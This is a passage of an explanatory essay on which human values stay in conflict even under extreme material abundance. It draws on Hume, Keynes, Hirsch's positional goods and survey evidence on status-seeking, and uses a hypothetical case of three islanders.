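# Which human values stay in conflict even under extreme material abundance

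## What material abundance would supply

Extreme material abundance is a hypothetical state in which everyone can have any quantity of any good that people can reproduce. Philosophers and economists have used versions of the idea since at least the eighteenth century to distinguish conflicts caused by shortage from conflicts with other causes. A second well would end a fight between two families over a village's only well, but more wells, churches and money would not resolve a conflict between two congregations that each want the whole village to worship in their own way. A conflict of wants that remains under extreme material abundance is a residual conflict.

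Which conflicts are residual matters for value aggregation, which is any procedure that turns the values of many people into one ranking, decision or goal, such as a vote or a planner's cost-benefit sum. If wealth would eventually end every conflict, the procedure would only have to work until there was enough for everyone. If some conflicts outlast wealth, its results will disappoint some people even then, and whoever designs it needs to know which conflicts those are.

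The definition covers only things that can be reproduced. Bread, medicine, houses, boats and recordings of symphonies all count, because one more serves as well as the last. The manuscript of a symphony in the composer's own hand does not count, and neither does a particular hill, first place in a competition or somebody else's love. No real economy could supply unlimited quantities of reproducible goods, since matter and energy eventually run out. The definition assumes an unlimited supply because any remaining shortage would make it impossible to tell whether a conflict came from that shortage or from the wants themselves.

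Economists use "scarcity" to mean more than a shortage of goods. Claassen (2009), in *Scarcity*, traces this usage to Lionel Robbins, who in 1932 defined economics by the allocation of scarce means among competing ends, material or otherwise. Time is one of those means. Someone who spends an afternoon composing cannot spend it sailing, however many boats are available. The philosopher David Gauthier, whom Claassen also discusses, thought a world without any scarcity unthinkable, because people find fulfilment in overcoming obstacles and would lose it if there were none. These points may both hold, but they concern hard choices within one person's life, which do not by themselves create conflict between people.

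An older way to have plenty is to want less. Claassen reports that some anthropologists have described hunter-gatherers as affluent because they wanted little and got it with little work. A society might also find peace this way, but only by changing what its members want, whereas extreme material abundance changes only the supply.

### Five terms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a preference as a subjective evaluation of one thing relative to another, as when a person would rather live by the sea than in town. Economists commonly treat the things compared as bundles of goods, while most philosophers treat them as propositions, or ways the world might be. The philosophers' reading suits residual conflicts better, because people also have preferences about who governs their city and how their neighbours bring up their children, and neither of these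 is part of a bundle of goods.

Utility is a number that represents preference. If someone prefers the sea to the town, the sea gets a higher number, say 2 against 1. In this simplest form only the order counts, so 200 against 1 would work equally well. The numbers do not measure pleasure or show whether one person wants a thing more than another does. Theorists can make the differences between the numbers meaningful by looking at which gambles among the outcomes a person would accept, but even that does not put two people on one scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow, who saw no sense in adding one individual's utility to another's.

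A feasible outcome is one that the circumstances allow. The *Glossary* of CORE Econ's economics textbook includes economic, physical and other constraints in those circumstances. If there is only enough timber for one house, it is not feasible for two families to have a house each, but it becomes feasible when there is enough timber for two.

A good is rival if one person's consumption of it reduces how much others can consume. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* contrasts a grain of rice, which only one person can eat, with Bruckner's Ninth Symphony, which one listener can enjoy without taking anything from the next. Rice would still be rival under abundance, but the rivalry would be harmless because there would always be another grain. The entry adds that taste can create rivalry over a good that is not itself rival, as when a filmgoer who cannot bear company loses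 something whenever anybody else walks into the cinema. A private cinema would satisfy that person, but not someone who could not bear the thought of anyone else seeing the film at all.

The Pareto principle holds that if everyone prefers one outcome to another, society should rank the preferred outcome higher. If every villager would rather have a working well than a dry one, the working well ranks higher for the village. Kenneth Arrow made this one of the conditions that any acceptable way of combining preferences must meet. The principle gives no guidance if even one person disagrees, and Amartya Sen proved that it can conflict with even a minimal right to decide one's own private affairs.

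### Hume on justice and plenty

The classic argument that plenty would end conflict comes from the Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of Justice*, the third section of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). Strictly, it is an argument about justice, by which Hume meant primarily the rules of property. He held that these rules arise solely from their usefulness to the public, so they would not exist in conditions where they were useless.

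Hume describes a world in which nature gives every person whatever the most voracious appetite could want. The weather is so mild that nobody needs clothes. Nobody ploughs or goes to sea, and people fill their days with music, poetry, contemplation and friendship. Every other social virtue flourishes there, but nobody has ever thought of justice. There would be no point in calling an object "mine" when, if somebody took it, "I need but stretch out my hand" to get another of equal value.

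When two people want the only house, each prefers to be the one who gets it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a set of preference rankings conflict free when no two of them put any pair of outcomes in opposite order, so these two rankings conflict. Building a second house doesn't change either ranking, but it makes another outcome feasible, in which both people have a house. Each likes that outcome as much as being the only one housed. They still disagree about who should have had the single house, but they no longer have any reason to care. This conclusion depends on assuming that neither minds the other having a house too.

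Everyday cases support Hume's conclusion. Nobody owns the air, though nothing is more necessary, and nobody wrongs a neighbour by breathing a lot of it. People treat land the same way in fertile countries with few inhabitants, and in some places they have recognised property in water but not in land because water was scarce. After a shipwreck, or in a starving city under siege, people take what they need to stay alive and nobody thinks it a crime. Justice applies between these extremes, where goods are neither unlimited nor hopelessly short. Hume had argued much the same earlier in *A Treatise of Human Nature*, in a passage from *Justice and Property* where "perfect abundance of every thing" destroys the idea of justice by making it useless. Tebble, a political theorist at King's College London, repeats the observation that contemporary political philosophers accept Hume's account almost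 unanimously.

Hume's argument is hard to fault for replaceable goods, but it is weak where it assumes that a lost object can be replaced by one of equal value. Abundance would let a person replace a lost loaf of bread but not a parent's grave, which is not obviously among the "external conveniencies" that Hume imagined in abundance.

How much this matters depends on what justice covers, and readers of Hume disagree about that. Several commentators, including Barry Stroud and Don Garrett, have complained that his theory deals with almost nothing except property in external goods, such as tables and chairs. Cruise's *Hume's Account of the Scope of Justice* replies that the theory covers any convention that solves a collective action problem (a situation in which people acting separately produce a result that is bad for them as a group), provided the convention meets certain moral standards.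 Justice would then include promises and law as well. Cruise may well be right about Hume, but this wider reading weakens the argument from plenty. The argument is sound on the narrow reading, where it covers only quarrels over goods. If justice also includes promises and law, plenty would make only one branch of it unnecessary, because people with all the goods they need could still break their word or hit each other.

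Hume also cites the poets' golden age, when rivers flowed with wine and milk and oaks yielded honey. But the poets describe this age as free of avarice, ambition, cruelty and selfishness, so its peace may owe as much to the change in people as to abundance. Hume recognized that these were separate suppositions. Elsewhere in the essay he considers the change in people alone, arguing that justice would have no use among people who cared for everyone else as much as for themselves, even if goods were as scarce as they are now.

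Estlund (2016) replies to that second supposition in *What Is Circumstantial about Justice?*, dropping the restriction to property and taking social justice to concern conflicts between people's aims and convictions generally. Estlund argues that morally flawless people could have such conflicts, so justice could still apply to them, but grants Hume that justice has no application where nothing puts people at odds. The paper is about moral perfection, not wealth, but the point seems to carry over, since a conviction about how people ought to live does not obviously weaken as its holder gets richer. John Rawls, who took up Hume's account of when justice is needed, also left room for this kind of opposition. In *A Theory of Justice*, the people who choose principles of justice must presume that even their spiritual aims may be opposed, as the aims of different religions may be.

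### Keynes's two classes of needs

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), published during a world depression, the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that the standard of life in "progressive countries" would be between four and eight times as high a century later. He asked readers to suppose it would be eight times as high. That is far short of unlimited abundance, but Keynes thought it might be enough, or nearly enough, to solve "the economic problem", the struggle for subsistence that humans had always faced. He assumed there would be no important wars and no important growth in population.

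Keynes answered the objection that human needs have no limit by dividing them into two classes. People feel absolute needs, such as the need for food, whatever other people's situation. They feel relative needs only if meeting those needs raises them above others and makes them feel superior. He thought absolute needs could be met, perhaps quite soon, to the point where people would prefer to give their energies to other things. Relative needs may be insatiable, because they rise with the general standard of living. A carriage, for example, stops setting its owner apart once everyone on the street has one.

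Keynes gives his reservation about the desire for superiority only a few lines, then reaches his conclusion as if only absolute needs counted. He did expect some people to go on blindly pursuing wealth, but the rest would no longer have to applaud them, and the love of money for its own sake would come to look like a "somewhat disgusting morbidity". He may be right about money, but this is a less convincing reason to expect the desire for superiority itself to fade, because people can compete over other things. In his age of leisure, for example, people will honour those who can teach them to live well. Only some people would receive that honour, and an eightfold rise in income would not obviously create more of it.

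### Four neglected wants, and a case

The relative needs are one of four kinds of want that the argument from plenty overlooks.

- A person may want a positional good, the economist Fred Hirsch's term, meaning here a good whose value to its holder depends on having more or ranking higher than others.
- A person may have a nosy preference, which is a preference about what other people do or have in matters that are their own.
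- A person may make an exclusive claim, wanting to be the only holder of a particular thing, place or relationship.
- A person may hold a sacred value, one that its holder refuses to trade for money or any other material benefit.

In a hypothetical case, Ada, Bo and Cy live under extreme material abundance, so they can have any quantity of any reproducible good. All three want health and fine houses, and they get both.

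Ada and Bo are composers, and each wants to be the most admired one there is. Both can have instruments, orchestras, concert halls and years of free time on request. Ada also wants to change her body beyond the human form. The technology to do this exists and uses no resources that anyone would miss. Cy wants no one anywhere to make such a change, even if Cy never meets them or hears of it.

Bo and Cy each want sole custody of the island, which is the ancestral home of both their families. Engineers could build an exact replica, but neither would accept it, because their ancestors did not live on it. The island also has a burial ground, and Cy will not accept payment of any kind to let it be disturbed.

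None of the three has to be cruel or greedy for these conflicts to arise. Hume's argument covers health and houses, which everyone can have without anyone objecting. Although music is one of the few occupations left in his land of plenty, his argument does not cover the composers, who fall under Keynes's relative needs. Neither writer's account of plenty covers Cy's objection to what Ada does with Ada's own body, two families who each want the same island to themselves, or graves that are not for sale.

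## Testing whether a conflict would outlast abundance

The wants of Ada, Bo and Cy are easy to sort because the case specifies them. In real disputes, what each side wants is less clear. Two countries that claim the same valley may want its water, which abundance would supply elsewhere, or they may want that particular valley. Three steps, taken in order, help to tell such cases apart.

1. List what each party wants for its own sake, and set aside whatever it wants only as a means to something else.
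2. Remove disagreements about facts by asking what each party would want if everyone had the same accurate information.
3. Let resources grow without limit, and look for an outcome that meets all the remaining wants together. If there is none, the conflict is residual.

### Setting aside means and mistakes

People can do the same thing for different reasons. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether people are likely to bring about a nearly ideal future, compares someone who wants to own as many books as possible with someone who finds it useful to be well read. Both buy books, but a good public library would satisfy only the second. One way to tell these wants apart is to imagine offering the person a substitute that serves the supposed purpose equally well. Someone who would still insist on the original wants it at least partly for its own sake.

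Setting aside what people value only as a means can also uncover conflicts. Forethought points out that people with very different outlooks agree on the value of health, wealth and autonomy partly because these help with almost any aim. For example, a hedonist thinks only pleasant experience makes a life good, while someone else may think a good life is one in which people get what they prefer. Both would vote for a new hospital. Once everyone is healthy, the hedonist may favour a featureless bliss in which people hardly have preferences any more, and the other may consider that a poor life. This difference becomes a conflict if they must plan a society together, but not if each plans only their own life.

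The second step matters because much moral disagreement is about facts. In Forethought's example, two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences for society. If one of them fears that doctors will pressure old people into it, a few decades of good records could settle the matter, but not for someone who thinks ending a life is wrong whatever the consequences. Similarly, Cy might object to Ada's new body only because Cy believes such changes drive people mad. Proof that they don't would then end the conflict. The rest of this analysis assumes that Cy would object even with that proof.

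### Letting resources grow

Utility functions make the third step easier to state exactly. Someone who cares only about what they themselves have, *x*, has a utility of the form *u*(*x*), with no term for anyone else. Suppose that everyone's utility has this form, that every good involved is reproducible, and that for each person there is a bundle of goods that no other bundle beats. Under abundance, everyone can have their best bundle at once, so they have nothing to dispute. Hume's land of plenty is such a world.

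Other people, such as Cy, have utility of the form *u*(*x*, *y*, *z*), where *x* is what they have, *y* is what others have and *z* is what others do. Let *a* equal 1 if Ada changes her body and 0 if she does not. Ada's utility might be the value of her goods plus *a*, and Cy's the value of Cy's goods minus *a*. Even when abundance raises the value of both sets of goods as high as it will go, Ada is better off if *a* is 1 and Cy is better off if *a* is 0. The conflict remains because no quantity of goods can make *a* both 1 and 0.

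Whether a conflict would outlast abundance depends on whether some feasible outcome satisfies everyone. The difference between the two forms is a good guide to this, but there are exceptions both ways. Someone who is glad when the neighbours prosper also cares about what others have, but this causes no conflict. Two people who each want the original manuscript of a symphony may care only about their own possessions and still conflict, because only one of them can own it.

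Finding such an outcome can take imagination. Forethought describes hedonists who want bliss and others who want wisdom, and suggests they might agree on a society whose members have plenty of both. It calls such views resource-compatible, meaning the same resources can almost fully satisfy both. Similar views are not always easier to reconcile. Two people who each care most about worshipping a different god may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

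Growth can also end some disputes that look purely moral. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, imagine a planner who cares mostly about consumers, many of whom want meat, and only a little about animals. In a poor economy the planner allows factory farming because it makes meat cheap. As the economy grows, the expense of doing without factory farming matters less, until even a tiny concern for animals is enough to end the practice. This works because the consumers object to reform only because of its cost. A campaigner who wanted nobody to eat meat would still be in conflict with them, however rich they became.

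Applied to the three islanders, the test gives these results.

| Want | Who holds it | Does it depend on others? | Under abundance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | All three | No | Everyone can have it |
| A fine house | All three | No | Everyone can have one |
| Orchestras, halls and free time | Ada and Bo | No | Both can have them |
| To be the most admired composer | Ada and Bo | Yes, on the other's standing | Residual conflict |
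| A body beyond the human form | Ada | No | Residual conflict with Cy |
| That nobody makes such a change | Cy | Yes, on what others do | Residual conflict with Ada |
| Sole custody of the island | Bo and Cy | Yes, on the other having no share | Residual conflict |
| An undisturbed burial ground | Cy | Yes, on what others do there | No conflict unless someone wants to disturb it |

Ada's want concerns only Ada, but it still leads to a residual conflict because a conflict needs only one party who minds. In the burial ground case, Cy's refusal to accept payment does not create a conflict by itself, since so far nobody wants to dig there. If Bo wanted to build on that spot and no other, there would be a conflict, and Bo could not resolve it by paying Cy.

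### Wants that are never full

A want is satiable if a finite amount of resources satisfies it almost completely, as with thirst. It is linear if twice the resources are always worth twice as much, as for a collector who values the ten-thousandth galaxy exactly as much as the first.

Linear wants, where satisfaction rises in proportion to quantity, complicate the third step. Under extreme material abundance, a collector of some reproducible thing could have any quantity on request but would always want more. At any finite level of wealth, two such collectors would each still gain from taking part of the other's share. Suppose they are dividing 100 units. If the split changes from 50/50 to 90/10, one collector loses 40 units' worth of satisfaction. If the total is 100,000, the same change in shares means a loss of 40,000, so they have more to fight over. Now suppose instead that their want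 is satiable, and that someone with *x* units is satisfied to the degree *x*/(*x* + 1). When the total is 100, the losing collector's satisfaction falls from about 98% to 91%. When it is 100,000, that collector is still 99.99% satisfied after the change and has almost no reason to fight.

Many wants may lie between these extremes. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, an article on how the prospect of much greater wealth might reduce conflict, uses logarithmic utility, in which every doubling of resources is worth the same. If two parties start with half each and the total grows a thousandfold, a party that keeps half gets about 92% of the improvement it would get by seizing nine-tenths. With linear utility the figure is about 56%. On the logarithmic assumption, a party that risks war for the larger share endangers a large gain for a small addition to it. The gap between half and nine-tenths doesn't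 disappear, but it is small relative to the gain from growth, so the argument against fighting is strongest when people face a single large leap in wealth and compare their prospects with what they have now.

A conflict between linear wants is therefore best recorded separately from one like the composers'. Both collectors gain when the total grows, and each minds the other's share only because those units could have been theirs. The composers still have only one first place between them, however much the total grows. But no finite amount of growth ends the collectors' conflict either, and galaxies can't be reproduced in any case. Bostrom and colleagues estimate that humanity could reach between 10^18 and 10^20 stars, so the supply is finite.

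How many people have unlimited wants is partly an empirical question. In *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, Bain and Bongiorno (2022) asked 7,860 people how much money they would want in their absolutely ideal life. In 86% of the countries, most people chose $10 million or less. The share who wanted as much as they could get ranged from 8% to 39% across countries. These results are encouraging, but the question was about money for one's own life, and people presumably answered with today's goods in mind. Even people who want unlimited money may value each additional million less than the last. They also tended to value power and success, so some may have wanted the money to get ahead of others.

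Great wealth might also change which wants matter most. People tend to spend first on whatever adds most to their satisfaction. Once they have nearly met their satiable wants, they spend extra money on the wants that fill slowest, even if those were weak at first. Suppose someone's utility is the logarithm of spending on comforts plus a thousandth of spending on some linear aim. This person spends the first 1,000 units on comforts and everything after that on the linear aim, so with a fortune of a million units, they spend 99.9% on the linear aim.

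Optimists hope that altruism will be the aim that takes longest to satisfy, because a person can eat only so many dinners but can always help one more stranger. Forethought accepts that spending will shift towards whichever aim takes longest to satisfy, but doubts that this will be altruism. A person might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want more copies of themselves, more galaxies to own or more shrines to their own image. As weak evidence, the essay puts total billionaire wealth at about $16 trillion. A 5% return on that would be $800 billion a year, and billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or roughly 6% of this assumed income. Someone who reinvests now may give later, so the figure doesn't show what billionaires ultimately want, but it does count against the idea that people automatically become generous once they have more than enough.

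If Forethought is right, people whose wants look satiable today could still compete over shares. Moral trade is an exchange that people with different moral aims both think improves the world. Forethought also expects that such trade would usually achieve little between two linear views.

### Whether reflection would remove what abundance leaves

Reflection might change what people want for its own sake, even though abundance does not. If people with accurate information and plenty of time to think would come to want the same things, some of the conflicts that remain under abundance could be temporary. This is reasonable to think because some disagreements come from errors that people would admit once they were pointed out. Forethought expects advanced AI to help people correct these errors and to let each person explore where millions of years of reflection would lead. Coherent extrapolated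 volition, the proposal that an AI act on the wants people would share if they knew more and had thought longer, depends on at least some such convergence.

Forethought nevertheless thinks widespread convergence is unlikely. People have done very little moral reflection so far, so their present agreement is weak evidence that they would still agree after much more of it. Two walkers who leave the same spot in slightly different directions are close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles. Some of the agreement also results from pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under intense pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. People may also choose not to act on what they would conclude after reflection. Someone buying a partner a birthday present may suspect that they would conclude, after endless ethical reflection, that the money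 should go to strangers, and still buy the present.

The essay's main argument is a dilemma. If there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks, the correct view may strike most people as alien, and they may refuse to act on it or avoid learning it. If there are no such truths, correcting people's errors leaves too many of their disagreements unsettled. Two people could both become utilitarians, who aim at the greatest total wellbeing, and still disagree about which experiences are best and what kinds of mind to create.

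This is persuasive on the essay's own question, which is whether people would agree closely enough to produce a nearly ideal future. Ending a residual conflict can take much less. Cy only has to stop minding what Ada does with her body, even if they still disagree about what a good body is. Agreement about values would help the composers less. Ada and Bo could hold identical views about music and morality, and each could still want to be the one people admire most.

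Surveys have tracked people's values through four decades of economic growth. *Is modernization widening cultural differences?* (Talhelm, 2026) discusses an analysis of the World Values Survey from 1981 to 2022. Across 40 questions about values, the variation between countries grew by 28% over that period, and on whether children should learn obedience it grew by 42%. The pattern remained when the analysts compared only countries that had taken part in the same rounds. In Hong Kong, the share of people who thought it important to teach children responsibility rose from about 19% to 52%, while in Canada it fell slightly, although income per person grew at a similar rate in both.

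Talhelm suggests that wealth sometimes gives people the means to act on differences they already had. Chinese provinces offer a test because some traditionally farmed rice, which needed far more cooperation between neighbours than the wheat farmed in others. Between 1982 and 2020, as income per person in China grew roughly a hundredfold, the correlation between a province's history of rice farming and collectivist ways of living, such as three generations sharing a home, rose from 0.18 to 0.38. With so few provinces, that rise could be chance. Wealth also doesn't always widen differences. Birth rates tend to fall and divorce rates to rise as countries modernise, and values within the European Union converged between 1992 and 2011. Talhelm guesses that money has more uniform effects on behaviour that depends directly on it, such as living alone, than on beliefs and values.

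*Global directions of change in moral norms* (Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues, 2025) is more encouraging about convergence. It tracked opinion on 33 moral issues using surveys from 94 societies, and asked 965 people in Greece and the United States which arguments could support each side of each issue. Opinion around the world tended to move towards the side better supported by arguments about harm, fairness and liberty, with a correlation of 0.63 across the issues. For example, the odds that someone would call homosexuality justifiable nearly doubled every decade. Equal rights for immigrants were a clear exception, losing support even though those arguments favoured them. The correlation doesn't prove that the arguments changed people's minds, but it is what we would expect if they had.

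These results are compatible. Strimling and colleagues found that opinion moved faster in societies that rely more on arguments about harm, fairness and liberty. If two countries start with 30% support for legal divorce, and one reaches 80% while the other reaches 45%, both have moved in the same direction but a 35-point gap has opened between them. The slower country may eventually catch up, but forty years of data can't show whether it will, and the economic growth in those years was tiny compared with what extreme material abundance would require.

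People can hold different values without coming into conflict. Parents in Hong Kong can teach responsibility while parents in Canada teach something else, and neither group gets in the other's way. The conflict that remains under abundance depends more on whether people mind how others live, and there is some evidence that they have come to mind less. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025) compared new data with data from twenty years earlier and found that norms had become more permissive overall, though stricter about the most vulgar and inconsiderate behaviour.

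### How the test goes wrong

The most common mistake is probably to record a means as an end. A government may describe a range of hills as an inseparable part of the homeland when its real concern is that an enemy could attack across them. If a mediator accepts this description, the conflict seems likely to outlast abundance, and nobody looks for a settlement that would make both countries safe. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* says that stable defence is possible even between parties with very unequal resources, though it does not argue this in detail. If that is right, a dispute over land wanted for security could end without either side giving up anything it values for its own sake.

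The government may have good reason not to correct the mistake, because a party that claims to want something for its own sake can demand more for giving it up. Its officials may also be unsure of their own reasons. A mediator can ask whether the officials would still want the hills if they had another reliable defence, and then see how they respond to a real offer of that defence.

The opposite mistake is to treat an end as a means. An engineer who assumed that Bo wanted the island for its beaches would offer a replica, and Bo would refuse it. Something people want as a means can also become an end. Families may first fight over a valley because they need its crops, and their descendants may want it because their grandparents died defending it. By then, a better food supply would not end the conflict. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* makes a similar point about war in general, that the effects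 of competition for resources would persist even if the competition vanished. The test therefore has to start from what people want now, whatever first made them want it.

Even a correct test result does not predict whether people will fight. Two countries in an arms race may each want only survival for its own sake, and abundance would let both survive, so there is no residual conflict between them. But each country's safety depends on what the other could do to it, and abundance would let both build as many weapons as they liked. They could go to war out of fear, even though both could have everything they want.

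## Goods whose value lies in ranking above others

Countries in an arms race may want to be ahead only to be safe, but Ada and Bo, the two composers, each want first place for its own sake.

Fred Hirsch introduced the term "positional goods" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), a book about why people in rich countries kept pursuing economic growth although its results disappointed them. He argued that growth can keep supplying more food, clothing and shelter, but people who have enough of these turn to suburban homes, leading jobs and status symbols, which growth cannot supply to everyone who wants them. Hirsch never gave the term a single clear definition, and later writers have used it in different ways. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, interprets Hirsch's term as covering scarce goods whose supply cannot grow, or can grow only slightly, without a loss of quality. This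 definition covers much more than goods whose value depends on ranking above others, and abundance would not affect all the goods it covers in the same way.

### Rank, crowding and fixed supply

Some of Hirsch's examples are things nobody can make more of, such as natural landscapes and Old Master paintings. A person may want a house on a certain shore purely for the view. If only that shore will do, the desire is for that particular place and has nothing to do with rank.

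Other examples are things that get worse as more people use them. Roads jam, and a suburb valued for its nearby open fields loses them when developers build another suburb further out. An "undiscovered" holiday spot loses that appeal once enough tourists find it, even if it looks as beautiful as before. Abundance would end most crowding, since engineers could build more roads and enough quiet beaches for everyone who wants one. But Hirsch also thought that people enjoy leading alone more than sharing the leadership, and even under abundance two people could not each be the sole head of the same organisation.

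The satisfaction of pure rank comes from being above other people. If race organisers gave every runner a gold medal, the medals would lose what made the runners want them. Hirsch attributed this satisfaction to motives such as envy, emulation and pride. Envy can set people against each other, though whether it deserves any weight in a collective decision is a separate moral question.

These cases are easy to confuse because rank in wealth often decides who gets the things in fixed supply. If two houses on the shore are for sale, the two highest bidders get the view. Similarly, when more people compete for the same few leading posts, they spend longer in education to get a job that their parents could have had with less. Tyssedal stresses that such wasteful competition can arise among people who care nothing for status. People who scramble to be richer than their neighbours may therefore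 want rank only as a means. Abundance would give them the income and the comfortable house they were competing for, but it would not help someone who wanted to be in charge.

Comparison can also matter without rank. The economist Robert Frank uses the term "positional goods" for goods whose value depends heavily on how they compare with others of the same kind. Tyssedal points out that this includes cases where nobody is trying to get ahead. For example, a pair of headphones may sound worse to its owner after an hour with a better pair. This puts the owner in conflict with no one, and under abundance the owner would get the better pair.

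### Why growth cannot raise average rank

*Allocating Positional Goods* (Xiao, 2025) defines a person's status, on a scale from 0 to 1, as the share of people strictly below them plus half the share at the same level.

In a group of four, each person is a quarter of the group and counts among the people at their own level. If all four have different ranks, the lowest has nobody below and only themselves at the same level, which gives 0 + 0.125 = 0.125. The next has a quarter of the group below, which gives 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.375. The four could also form two tiers of two, or all be equal.

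| Arrangement | Lowest | Second lowest | Second highest | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four distinct ranks | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.875 | 0.5 |
| Two tiers of two | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Everyone equal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The mean never changes because each pair of people always adds 0.25 to the total. The higher-ranked person gets all of it, or each gets 0.125 if they tie. Four people make six pairs, which add up to 1.5, and each person also gets 0.125 for their own place, so the total is 2 and the mean is 0.5. Wealth does not appear in the formula, so if all four became a thousand times richer and stayed in the same order, every number in the table would be the same.

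This depends on counting a tie as half a win, which is an assumption about what people want. Xiao also considers versions that give ties more or less weight. If a tie counts as a full win, people mind only having others above them, and equality gives all four the highest possible status, 1. If a tie counts for nothing, equality gives all four a status of 0. Abundance might therefore satisfy everyone at once if, unlike Ada and Bo, they would not mind sharing the top position, at least where the ranking is by reproducible goods.

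Even when average status is fixed, the total satisfaction people get from it can vary, because some care about status more than others. Suppose Ada and Bo are the only two people in a ranking, where the winner gets 0.75 units of status and the loser gets 0.25. If a full unit is worth 10 to Ada and 2 to Bo, total satisfaction is 7.5 + 0.5 = 8 if Ada wins, but only 2.5 + 1.5 = 4 if Bo wins. Adding their satisfactions assumes that both can be measured on a common scale, which Arrow would have rejected. Even if we accept the sum, it only gives us a reason to prefer that Ada wins, and Bo would still lose.

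### How strongly people care

Researchers usually measure concern for rank by asking people to choose between having more than others and having more in absolute terms. In *Is More Always Better?* (1998), Solnick and Hemenway put such choices to students, faculty and staff at an American university. One choice was between earning $50,000 a year while others earned $25,000 and earning $100,000 while others earned $200,000, with the same prices in both cases. About 48% chose the smaller income. Another was between one week of holiday when others had none and two weeks when others had four, and only 20% chose the single week. Respondents cared most about rank when the choice concerned their own attractiveness or praise from a supervisor.

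*How Much Do We Care About Absolute Versus Relative Income and Consumption?* (Alpizar, Carlsson and Johansson-Stenman, 2001) estimated how much rank is worth to a person, which these shares do not measure. It asked 325 students in Costa Rica to make a series of choices for an imagined grandchild. Each choice was between a society where the grandchild earned 300,000 colones a month and the average was 360,000, and an alternative where the average was lower. The grandchild's income in the alternative fell a little further with each question. When a student stopped choosing the alternative, that showed how much of the grandchild's income the student would give up to put the grandchild ahead.

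On average, about 45% of the gain from a small rise in income came from having more relative to others. The figure was 40% under a second model, in which satisfaction equals a person's own income minus a fraction of the average income. In that model, if everyone's income rises by 100, each person gains only as much satisfaction as they would from a rise of 60 for themselves alone.

Few of the students were close to this average. About 44% cared hardly at all about relative income, and 31% cared about almost nothing else. Alpizar and colleagues suggest that some may have used a simple rule to save effort or given answers that fit their self-image. The students also cared more about relative standing in cars and housing than in holidays and insurance. Yet about half of them chose rank over a longer holiday, compared with only a fifth of Solnick and Hemenway's respondents in a similar choice.

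*Revisiting Positional Choice* (Behringer, Endres and van Treeck, 2024) reports a survey of 1,552 people in Germany, who could also answer that they had no preference. Respondents could have €3,000 a month after tax while others had €2,000, or €4,000 while others had €6,000. Only 32.8% chose the smaller income, although being ahead cost them a quarter of their income, compared with half in the American question. For working hours, 25.3% chose to be ahead of others, and for debt, 16.4% did. A child's IQ was the only item on which more people chose the higher rank than the higher amount, preferring a child with an IQ of 100 where other children averaged 90 to one with 110 where others averaged 120. Those who chose the higher rank may have had competition for jobs in mind, in which case they wanted it as a means of helping the child get a job.

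In each of these surveys many people, and usually most, did not choose the smaller income that put them ahead. In *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?*, Greene and Nelson (2007) found that answers to their own surveys depended on how they set up the question and how much the respondents knew. They argue that people's actual choices show they care more about real income than relative income. Some migrants, for instance, leave a place where they rank fairly high for a richer one where they start near the bottom.

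Another objection is that people who choose the smaller income may not want to be ahead. Celse (2012), in *Is the positional bias an artefact?*, argues that Solnick and Hemenway's design did not separate a taste for status from a taste for equality. In their income question, the gap between the respondent and others is $25,000 in one world and $100,000 in the other. Someone who dislikes large gaps would choose the first, and might like it even more if everyone earned $50,000. Researchers can check this by adding a third option in which everyone has the same amount.

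The objection matters a great deal for residual conflict because abundance could satisfy people who want equality, or who only want not to be behind, but not two people who each want to be ahead of the other. Behringer and colleagues found that people who often compare themselves with others were more likely to choose the higher rank. For income, each extra point on a seven-point scale of comparison went with a rise of about four percentage points in the likelihood of that choice. This is good evidence that comparison affects the answers, but people who compare a lot may simply hate being behind.

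An experiment with real purchases avoids some of these problems. In *Status Goods*, Bursztyn, Ferman and colleagues (2017) worked with an Indonesian bank that restricted its platinum credit card to people with high incomes. They offered some customers the platinum card and others a plain-looking card with the same benefits at the same price. Of those offered the platinum card, 21.0% took it, compared with 13.7% of those offered the plain one. Platinum cardholders also tended to use the card where others would see it, such as in restaurants, and 48% of those who did so passed up discounts they could have had with another card.

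The researchers then offered platinum cardholders an upgrade to a more expensive "diamond" card with no extra benefits. Among those who received only the offer, 22% accepted. Among those who also learned that the bank had recently lowered the income requirement for platinum, 41% did. Their platinum cards worked as before, but people with lower incomes could now get them too. This comes close to directly observing the desire that causes conflict under abundance, since these customers paid for a card that others could not get. The sample included only 93 customers, however, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

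In a further experiment, 405 people recruited online chose between a gift certificate for luxury clothes and one for ordinary clothes. Those who had first written about something that made them proud of themselves wanted the luxury brand less. Bursztyn and colleagues conclude that thinking well of oneself may substitute for impressing others. If so, some people want status as a means to self-respect, which everybody can have.

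None of this evidence measures what people would want if they already had every reproducible good. Hirsch expected status to account for more of what people get from consumption as they grew richer. But *Are there social limits to growth?*, a discussion paper on Hirsch's thesis, finds no general reason to expect more status-seeking in richer societies, because changes in prices may outweigh the effect. Prices would hardly restrain anyone under extreme abundance, so the paper gives only limited reason to expect the same there. The safest conclusion is that a substantial minority of people care a lot about rank, many others care little, and nobody knows how the proportions would change.

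### Taxing the contest or putting it to use

Trying to persuade people to stop comparing themselves with others does not reliably work. When the economists Shigeoka and Yamada told people in Britain that comparing incomes might make them worse off, those people compared more, apparently because they had learned that others did it too. The same information had no effect in the United States.

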